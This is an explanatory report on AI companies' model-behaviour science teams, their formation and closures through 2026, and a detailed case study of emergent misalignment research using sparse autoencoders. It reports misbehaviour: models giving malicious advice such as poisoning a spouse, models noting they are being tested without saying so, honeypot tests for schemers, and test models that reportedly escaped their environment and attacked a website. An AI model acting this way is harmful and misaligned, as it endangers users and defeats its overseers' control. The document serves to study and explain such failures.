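# Teams inside AI companies that study how models behave instead of training the largest ones

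## What these teams do and how they differ from the teams that train models

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have training teams that build their main models and smaller science teams that mainly study how models behave. Science teams investigate why a model gave a certain answer, what happens inside it, what damage it could do and what people use it for. Companies have no common name for these teams and list them under headings such as interpretability, alignment, preparedness and red teaming.

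The behaviour of large models needs studying because nobody writes it line by line, as a programmer writes an ordinary program. Engineers set up a training process that produces working models, but how those models work is then an open question. According to the front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes, "nobody really knows how they work internally".

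### How companies make a large model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, have many billions of weights.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Engineers feed the model a vast body of text and have it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions. OpenAI has a Training team that works on architecture, datasets and training efficiency. According to the company's job advertisement *Researcher, Training*, this team produces the models, including GPT-4o, that OpenAI uses in its research and products.

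Post-training then shapes how the model acts. Researchers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a scoring system grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also has a separate team for this, and *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* places the team's research at the final step before a model reaches millions of users.

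Before release, the company tests the model, decides on safeguards and usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, abilities and risks. Much of the science teams' work feeds into this stage, though some starts earlier. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* describes a team that studies whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, and the company already monitors that reasoning in its largest reinforcement learning runs.

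### Looking from outside and from inside

A researcher with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The outputs include the chain of thought, which is the working that many models write out before they answer. A researcher with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input, and they change with every token, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its weights and activations.

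An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and most evaluations need only black-box access. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and checking that it does. The word covers both an engineering task and a research question, which is one reason science teams and training teams are hard to separate.

It is uncertain how useful black-box methods will remain. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects monitorability by black-box methods to decline as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than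 earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### The main kinds of science team

Interpretability teams study what happens inside a model when it produces its behavior. Anthropic wants its team to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from its actual computation. These teams usually produce a paper together with a tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into English. The researchers started with two copies of a model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. The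 training doesn't require the description to be accurate or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. They applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test although its output never mentioned one.

Alignment science is the study of how to get a model to do what people intend, and how the attempt can fail. It produces training methods, evaluations, monitors and papers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* gives the example of "confessions", in which researchers train a model to follow its answer with an honest report of where the answer fell short, including any instruction it ignored or trick it used to raise its score. Another OpenAI group, described in *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, first builds a demonstration of a model going badly wrong and then turns it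 into a repeatable evaluation.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. In the company's "honeypot" evaluations, researchers place a model in a realistic situation, drawn from actual use, where it has an opportunity for sabotage that a well-aligned model would be very unlikely to take. Shah and Farquhar guess that these tests miss a very competent schemer (a model that hides its aims) but may catch an early, clumsier one.

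Teams that test for dangerous capabilities, often called red teams, try to find the most a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team covers cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and also tries to anticipate what the next models will be able to do. It provides evidence to decision-makers in government, industry and the company itself, and builds prototype defences. Google uses such testing in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the security and deployment measures expected at each level of dangerous capability. The company publishes risk assessments under the framework, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

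Studying how people use models and how models affect them takes skills closer to those of social science. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 users told the team what they hope for and fear from AI. The team also analysed millions of interactions with AI agents to see how much autonomy people give them and whether that changes with experience. It publishes its results as reports and datasets, and also uses them to propose changes to Claude's behaviour. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* describes a group that studies how the public could have a say in a model's values and what happens when people treat a model as if it were human.

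### How a science team differs from a training team

The most obvious difference is that a training team delivers a model for the rest of the company to use, while a science team delivers findings. These may take the form of an evaluation, a monitor, a section of a system card, or a recommendation to change the training data.

Their experiments also tend to be smaller. A frontier training run occupies a large part of a company's computers for weeks or months. By contrast, an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), by participants in the company's fellowship programme, used activations from a single layer of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about 7 billion weights. The fellows wanted a quicker way to interpret long conversations using a model's activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few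 active features out of many. It works token by token, so even a short conversation can yield thousands of features to interpret. The fellows instead averaged the activations over each turn of the conversation and trained the sparse autoencoder on the averages.

In one test conversation, the model had wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The token-by-token features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an investigator would want to know. A second model, used as a judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for picking out the right turn from a set of ten, with 74% success against 95% for the token-by-token features. Anthropic asks readers to treat such results like a colleague's remarks at a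 lab meeting.

Some experiments are larger. The tool for turning activations into English needed two copies of the model under study, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models studied. Still, a science team can often learn something useful from a model far below the frontier, while a training team has to deliver the frontier model itself.

The two kinds of team also judge success differently. OpenAI wants its Training team's models to be "world-class in every respect", and that team has little reason to spend time on a technique that does not improve the model. For a science team, a disappointing result can be worth publishing. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tried sparse autoencoders on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Shah and Farquhar list this change of direction as one of the ways the team has influenced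 the field.

The line between these teams and the ones that train models is blurred, and at several companies it is becoming more so. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that studies risks but also develops methods and datasets for training Claude, and works on the assistant's persona. Google DeepMind's safety researchers used to avoid the current priorities of Gemini, the company's main model family, because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now work closely with the Gemini teams to get their methods into production. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that aims to build base models that are both safer and more capable, and to evaluate them during training. Judged by its main output, that team is probably closer to a training team, though it sits in the company's safety division. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on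 its alignment blog, calls alignment and safety research the shared work of many teams.

"Model behaviour" can also refer to a product role, which is easily confused with the scientific one. OpenAI's job listing *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience* is for people who will shape ChatGPT's default character (how it communicates, responds to users, and acts in different contexts and languages). They decide what good interaction looks like, then use post-training to bring the model closer to it. If a model flatters its users, a science team would try to find out what in the training caused the flattery and whether it comes with other faults. The product team would decide how warm the model should be, then train and test it until it reaches that level. Both teams write evaluations, but the product team's evaluations measure how closely the model matches a chosen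 design.

### The teams in late 2026

*Research*, Anthropic's list of its research teams, had seven entries at the start of December 2026. Engineering falls outside the definition of a science team, and so does the team named Science, which explores how AI can speed up scientific progress. Anthropic has brought three of the other five together in the Anthropic Institute, under company co-founder Jack Clark.

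OpenAI's job advertisements describe at least six science teams. One, described in *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), studies models' internal representations and tries to build models whose representations are easier to understand. Another, Preparedness, measures and predicts dangerous capabilities and keeps safeguards up to date with them, according to *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided Preparedness's work among other groups, but OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's safety teams now report to a vice-president of research and safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

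Meta's arrangements are less settled. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, a safety start-up, in June 2026 and let them go about three months later. A Meta spokesman said Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's models, remains focused on safety, alignment and risk management, according to a Korean news report on the dismissals (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*).

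| Company | Science teams | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability; Alignment; Frontier Red Team; Societal Impacts; Economics | The last three form the core of the Anthropic Institute |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment Team, with groups for interpretability, monitoring and control of agents, alignment, oversight, evaluations and frontier safety | One main team, as Shah and Farquhar describe it; frontier safety work now extends to many teams across Google |
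| OpenAI | Alignment Science; CoT Monitorability; Interpretability; Misalignment Research; Preparedness; Trustworthy AI | Safety teams answer to the vice-president of research and safety |
| Meta | Safety, alignment and risk management staff | Within Superintelligence Labs |
| Microsoft | AI Red Team, which dates from 2018 | Attacks the company's AI products to find faults before release; closer to security testing than to the study of how models work |

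Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some safety tests of their models but have said little publicly about any permanent teams that study how models behave. Much of China's published work on frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute.

### Who should do this work, and where

People who want these models studied disagree about who should do it and where. Some favour a separate team inside the company, which has access to the models and some freedom from the release schedule. Others would put the same people on the training teams, because they think knowledge of a model matters little unless it changes the next one. A third group wants people outside the company to do the work, because a company has reasons to play down bad news about its own product.

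Outside organisations can also study models from inside a company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from a secure environment on its premises.

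## How the teams were formed, merged and closed, 2015 to 2026

Interpretability at AI companies began with a few people at Google who wanted to see what an image-recognition network had learned. In June 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka gave such a network a picture, chose a layer, and gradually changed the pixels to strengthen whatever that layer had detected, which turned clouds into birds, for example. When they had the network produce dumbbells from random noise, each one had an arm attached, which suggested that the network had not learned to distinguish a dumbbell from the arm holding it. Google released the method as DeepDream, and it became better known as a way of making art.

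By 2017 Olah and his colleagues could adjust random noise until it strongly activated a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, which gave a rough picture of what that neuron responds to. Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018 and led a team there called Clarity. In March 2020 the team published its work on circuits, small groups of connected neurons that together compute something a person can recognise. At least in places, a person could read the weights between neurons as a procedure. For example, one neuron in a vision network responded to cars, and the weights leading into it favoured windows in the upper part of the image and wheels in the lower part.

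Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with a group of former colleagues, including Olah. They wanted a company that gave more weight to safety as models grew. Anthropic had an interpretability team from the start, which turned from images to language. In its first long paper, published in December 2021, the team worked out how very small models with one or two layers copy patterns from earlier in a text. The team still exists, though it changed its research aims in December 2026.

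### OpenAI, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to find a way to control AI much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In October Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up a second OpenAI team, Preparedness, to assess catastrophic risks, including nuclear threats (Roth, 2023, *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI*).

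After its head of trust and safety stepped down, OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and replaced the whole division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems was responsible for deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed the underlying models, and Superalignment worked on systems more intelligent than people, which did not exist yet.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the middle of May 2024, and within days Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike publicly criticized the company, which The Verge covered in *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. John Schulman, a co-founder like Sutskever, took over the alignment work, but in August he left for Anthropic,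 where Leike had already gone. Fortune (2024) quoted him as writing that he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment".

OpenAI published some of the team's work after the team closed. A June 2024 study used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4's activations into 16 million features, and Sutskever and Leike were still among its authors.

The number of people the company lost is uncertain. In a second Fortune (2024) article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that about 30 staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) before the departures, and 16 after them. This is one critic's count, and it depends on whom he regarded as a safety researcher. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record.

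A third team, AGI Readiness, closed in October 2024. It was led by Miles Brundage and advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. When Brundage announced the closure and his own departure, he thought neither was prepared. Part of the team's work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the rest of the staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

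By then OpenAI had started another team with a similarly broad remit. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced Mission Alignment on September 25, 2024, the day that the chief technical officer, Mira Murati, and two senior researchers said they were leaving. Joshua Achiam led the team, which was supposed to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. It had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, which Platformer revealed in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", and OpenAI confirmed to Ropek (2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*) that the others had new roles in the company.

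AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment were closer to advisory groups than to laboratories, so their closure is weaker evidence about the study of models than the end of Superalignment is. Press accounts usually count all three as safety teams.

### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams and part of its research under one person, Mia Glaese. She had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, and became vice-president of research and safety. Zeff first reported the change in Wired, after seeing a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving.

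Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier in decisions about models and launches. That week the company had released GPT-5.6, which it said showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

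Several other people left that summer. Achiam resigned a few days before Heidecke's exit became public, only months after taking his new title. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Agarwal's departure also mattered for the structure because she had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the committee under which OpenAI consolidated its safety governance in 2025.

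### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness had survived all of this, though its heads changed quickly. In July 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had moved Mądry to another research role. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare, because he wanted to build things again after years in management. Dylan Scandinaro took over in February 2026. When the merger became public that July, OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

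In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for preparing for catastrophic AI risks at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its areas, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. One person told the Financial Times that staff were increasingly anxious that the company was not paying enough attention.

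An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim on August 18, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW, which had first repeated the story without asking OpenAI for comment, added the denial and acknowledged that it should have asked.

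The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe a set of leaders divided by subject, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. In support of the newspaper, OpenAI's reply named no head of Preparedness. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) also says that Scandinaro was given a different focus, though this short news item relies on the newspaper's report. In support of OpenAI, its job advertisements still described a Preparedness team in late 2026. Most likely, the name and the tasks survived, but the team no longer had its own leader. In its original article, TNW complained that no single team now had an overall view. If the spokesperson was right, Jain at least has that view, while also overseeing everything else in safety.

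The timing drew as much attention as the change itself. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Preparedness had been set up to anticipate events close to this kind. There is no public evidence that the attack led to the reorganisation. The merger of safety and research had become public about three weeks before the reported closure, so an existing plan explains the timing at least as well.

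### Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and gave it considerable independence for years. By 2016, DeepMind had researchers working on the safety of advanced AI. In October 2017 it added an ethics and society group, which had eight full-time staff and planned to reach about 25 within a year. The group also had six unpaid outside fellows, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

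Google's research division had an Ethical AI team. One of its two leaders, Timnit Gebru, left in disputed circumstances in December 2020. In February 2021 Google moved the team into a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak. It fired the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, a day after announcing the move.

In April 2023, Google announced that it was combining DeepMind with its Brain research team in a single unit, Google DeepMind. A year later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the responsible AI teams in Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to the company's central Trust and Safety group, which was expanding its testing.

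Google DeepMind formed a larger safety and alignment organisation in February 2024. That August, its AGI safety team, which included the company's interpretability researchers, reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Shah and Farquhar summarised the team's recent work in July 2026, and nothing public suggests that Google has moved the team since.

On August 5, 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He oversees "Gemini model development, Frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams" (quoted in 9to5Google, 2026).

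Competition seems to have been the main cause. Google had delayed its next flagship Gemini model by two months because the model trailed rivals in areas such as coding, according to Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people. The co-founder Sergey Brin had urged staff to commit fully to Gemini. The day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff at a meeting that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind for the corporate side of Google. Staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to that research. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the change further reduced the laboratory's independence, and one called it a small step in a long trend.

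Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI Responsibility team, about 90 people, into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and employees' messages, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google planned to complete the move in early September.

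The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, so it counts as a science team. If it was one of the "nontechnical" teams that executives had mentioned earlier in August, that was a poor description of its work.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down, according to the Journal's report as recounted in Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions a concern among staff that the team would be less able to find cybersecurity threats in new models.

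Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, assured staff that its remit would stay the same. She said the team would keep its computing resources, headcount and access to DeepMind, and that Google would continue to support outside publication.

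If Google keeps these promises, it will resolve most of the concern about access but much less of the concern about independence. A team that tests models for weapons risks now belongs to the division that presents those models to governments, and that division has an obvious interest in reassuring results. The team's staff evidently did not think the change gave them more distance from the people who train Gemini, though one could argue that it gave them some.

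The move also reverses the direction of the 2024 transfer, when Pichai wanted responsibility staff closer to the models. It is unclear how many of the 90 had arrived in that transfer. DeepMind kept some safety teams, which cover model behaviour, privacy and security, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary that deserves some caution.

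### Microsoft and Meta

In 2020 Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members, who helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. It closed the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules.

Meta's fundamental research laboratory, FAIR, opened in 2013 under Yann LeCun. It was much broader than a science team, but it let researchers study models without having to release one. Its head, Joelle Pineau, left in 2025. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the newer group building its next large models. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company. Meta also had a separate Responsible AI team, which it broke up in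 November 2023, moving most of its members to generative AI products. The safety specialists Meta hired from Virtue AI in 2026 stayed for about three months.

### How long teams last and where the work goes

| Team | Period | What happened around the change |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, OpenAI | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Closed October 2024 | Its leader resigned |
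| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | September 2024 to early 2026 | Its leader received a new title |
| Preparedness, OpenAI | From October 2023; closure in July 2026 disputed | Safety and research had just merged |
| AI Responsibility, Google | Move planned for September 2026 | DeepMind had a new head |
| Ethics and society, Microsoft | Closed March 2023 | Company-wide job cuts |
| Interpretability, Anthropic | 2021 to the present | New research aims in December 2026 |

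Superalignment lasted ten months, Mission Alignment about sixteen, and Preparedness at least 33. New frontier models now replace old ones within months, so even a short-lived team may see several generations. But Superalignment had planned a four-year research programme and did not last long enough to complete it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has lasted about five years, and DeepMind's work on AGI safety roughly ten. A co-founder of Anthropic started its interpretability team, which may have protected it, but Superalignment also had a co-founder and was still closed. There are too few cases to support any single explanation. Press coverage also distorts the picture, because journalists report closures but not the teams that continue.

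Changes to these teams tend to come when a leader leaves or the company reorganises its top management, in either order. Superalignment's leaders resigned before the public learned that the team was gone, while Heidecke left after a reorganisation had reduced the standing of his post. Pressure to release models faster contributed to several of the changes. Chen said so directly at OpenAI, and it was a factor throughout Google's August reshuffle. None of the companies said it was closing a team because its research was poor or its findings were unwelcome.

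The tasks usually stay in the company. OpenAI reassigned most of the staff of its closed teams, and Google moved its responsibility team whole. But the company usually loses someone who works only on that subject and can argue for it when time and computing power are short. Jain, for example, is now responsible for biological, chemical and cyber risks as part of a much larger job.

The best-known researchers often leave for a competitor. Olah, Leike and Schulman all went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and each time OpenAI lost a team or its leader. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months, then joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up co-founded by Lilian Weng, who had run safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke.

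## How a science team explains a behaviour: the case of emergent misalignment

In June 2025, between the team closures of 2024 and the merger of 2026, a group at OpenAI published a partial explanation of a strange result from outside the company. A model that had learned to write insecure code had also begun to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The discovery and the attempts to explain it are well documented, so they are a good example of what a science team does.

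### An accidental discovery

Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, and his colleagues found the effect by accident and described it in February 2025. They had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. After they trained GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, for instance, it described its approach to decisions as "bold", although the examples never mentioned risk.

They tried insecure code next. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how they collected 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw that the text didn't mention. They used this small, specialised dataset to train the finished GPT-4o model further, a process called fine-tuning. The model then rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The alignment score led the researchers to look further.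 The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but when they wrote that they were fed up with their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

The model gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer figure, since Betley's group picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

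The group also compared this model with several others, to exclude simpler explanations.

| Comparison model | Harmful answers to ordinary questions | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no further training | Almost none | The questions provoke any model |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | No similar effect | Any training on code is enough |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests | Far fewer | The training only removed safeguards |
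| Fine-tuned on the same insecure code, presented as material for a security course | Few | The code itself is the cause |

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) treats the security-course comparison as the one that defines emergent misalignment. Both datasets contained the same code, and only the apparent intention behind it differed.

When a longer version of the study came out, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute called the method sound in comments published in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*. Betley's group could not explain the effect, however. They could fine-tune GPT-4o but had no access to its activations.

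### Finding out how general the effect was

OpenAI's researchers did have that access. Before using it, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested whether the effect was limited to code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 of Betley's questions. Another model graded the replies, and counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers then read a sample of the worst replies themselves.

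Training on wrong advice in any of the eight subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Two more experiments narrowed down the possible causes. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of that training cannot fully explain the effect. The team also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It became misaligned too, even though a grader's score contains very little information compared with 6,000 written answers, so the researchers inferred that the training was probably drawing on something the model already contained. o3-mini's chain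 of thought sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy persona".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To look for that something, the team used a sparse autoencoder. Let x be the activation at one layer, whose individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person, and f the much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. In its standard form, the autoencoder computes f from x and then tries to rebuild x from f:

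f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of weights, b_e and b_d are lists of constants, and training sets all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and x′ is the rebuilt activation. Training tries to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use many features at once, and each would be as hard to interpret as the original numbers.

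Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3, 2), the autoencoder has three features, and b_e and b_d are zero. Let the rows of W_e be (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). Then W_e x = (1, −1, 2), and ReLU turns this into f = (1, 0, 2). Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. If the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2), which equals x.

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Switching off the first feature would give a reconstruction of (2, 2), with a squared error of 1 and a loss of 1.2, so the feature is worth keeping. With λ = 2, the loss would be 6 with the feature and 5 without it, so the sparser description would have the lower loss despite its error.

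Wang and colleagues used a variant that controls sparsity directly by keeping the 64 largest features for each token and setting the rest to zero. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, and they trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which has only been pretrained. They chose the base model because they suspected that the concepts behind the effect had formed during pretraining.

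### From two million features to ten

Next, the researchers ran the model on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after. They did this for nine misaligned models, ranked the features by their average increase and kept the top 1,000.

A large increase in a feature does not show that the feature causes misalignment, because fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once and a feature can rise together with misalignment without contributing to it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found that the size of a feature's increase did not predict whether it could cause misalignment.

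Steering tests whether a feature causes a behaviour. While the model is running, the researcher replaces the activation x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. In the small example, adding the third feature's direction with α = 2 turns (3, 2) into (5, 4). The autoencoder then gives f = (1, 0, 4), so the third feature has doubled and the others are unchanged. Features in a real model overlap, so the result is rarely this clean.

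If the original GPT-4o starts giving malicious answers when a researcher adds the direction d, then d is enough to produce them, because the weights and the questions haven't changed. Subtracting d from a misaligned model tests whether its behaviour depends on d.

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features and kept the 40 with the strongest effect. They then tried those 40 at different strengths, allowing no more than 10% of answers to be incoherent, and found ten that could both make the original model misaligned and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

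Vetter and colleagues also steered three of their models with randomly chosen features, 50 in each. This is an important check because steering a model strongly enough in any direction can disrupt it. At their best strengths, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features the researchers had selected by meaning.

To find out what the ten features represented, the OpenAI team read the texts that activated them most. The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the people they had shot at. In chat logs, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), especially those asking the model to play a character with no rules. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the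 other features related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

The researchers also tested why fine-tuning would strengthen such a feature. They steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the training answers. It got better at predicting the wrong answers in every subject and worse at predicting nearly all the correct ones. This suggests that pretraining on human writing teaches a model many characters, including nasty ones, and that strengthening a nasty character is an easy way to make bad advice about cars more probable. The character's other habits would then come with it.

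### Retraining the misaligned model

If fine-tuning had only strengthened an existing character, a little good data might weaken it again. The team tested this by fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to reduce its misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5%.

The repair was incomplete, however. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above its original level.

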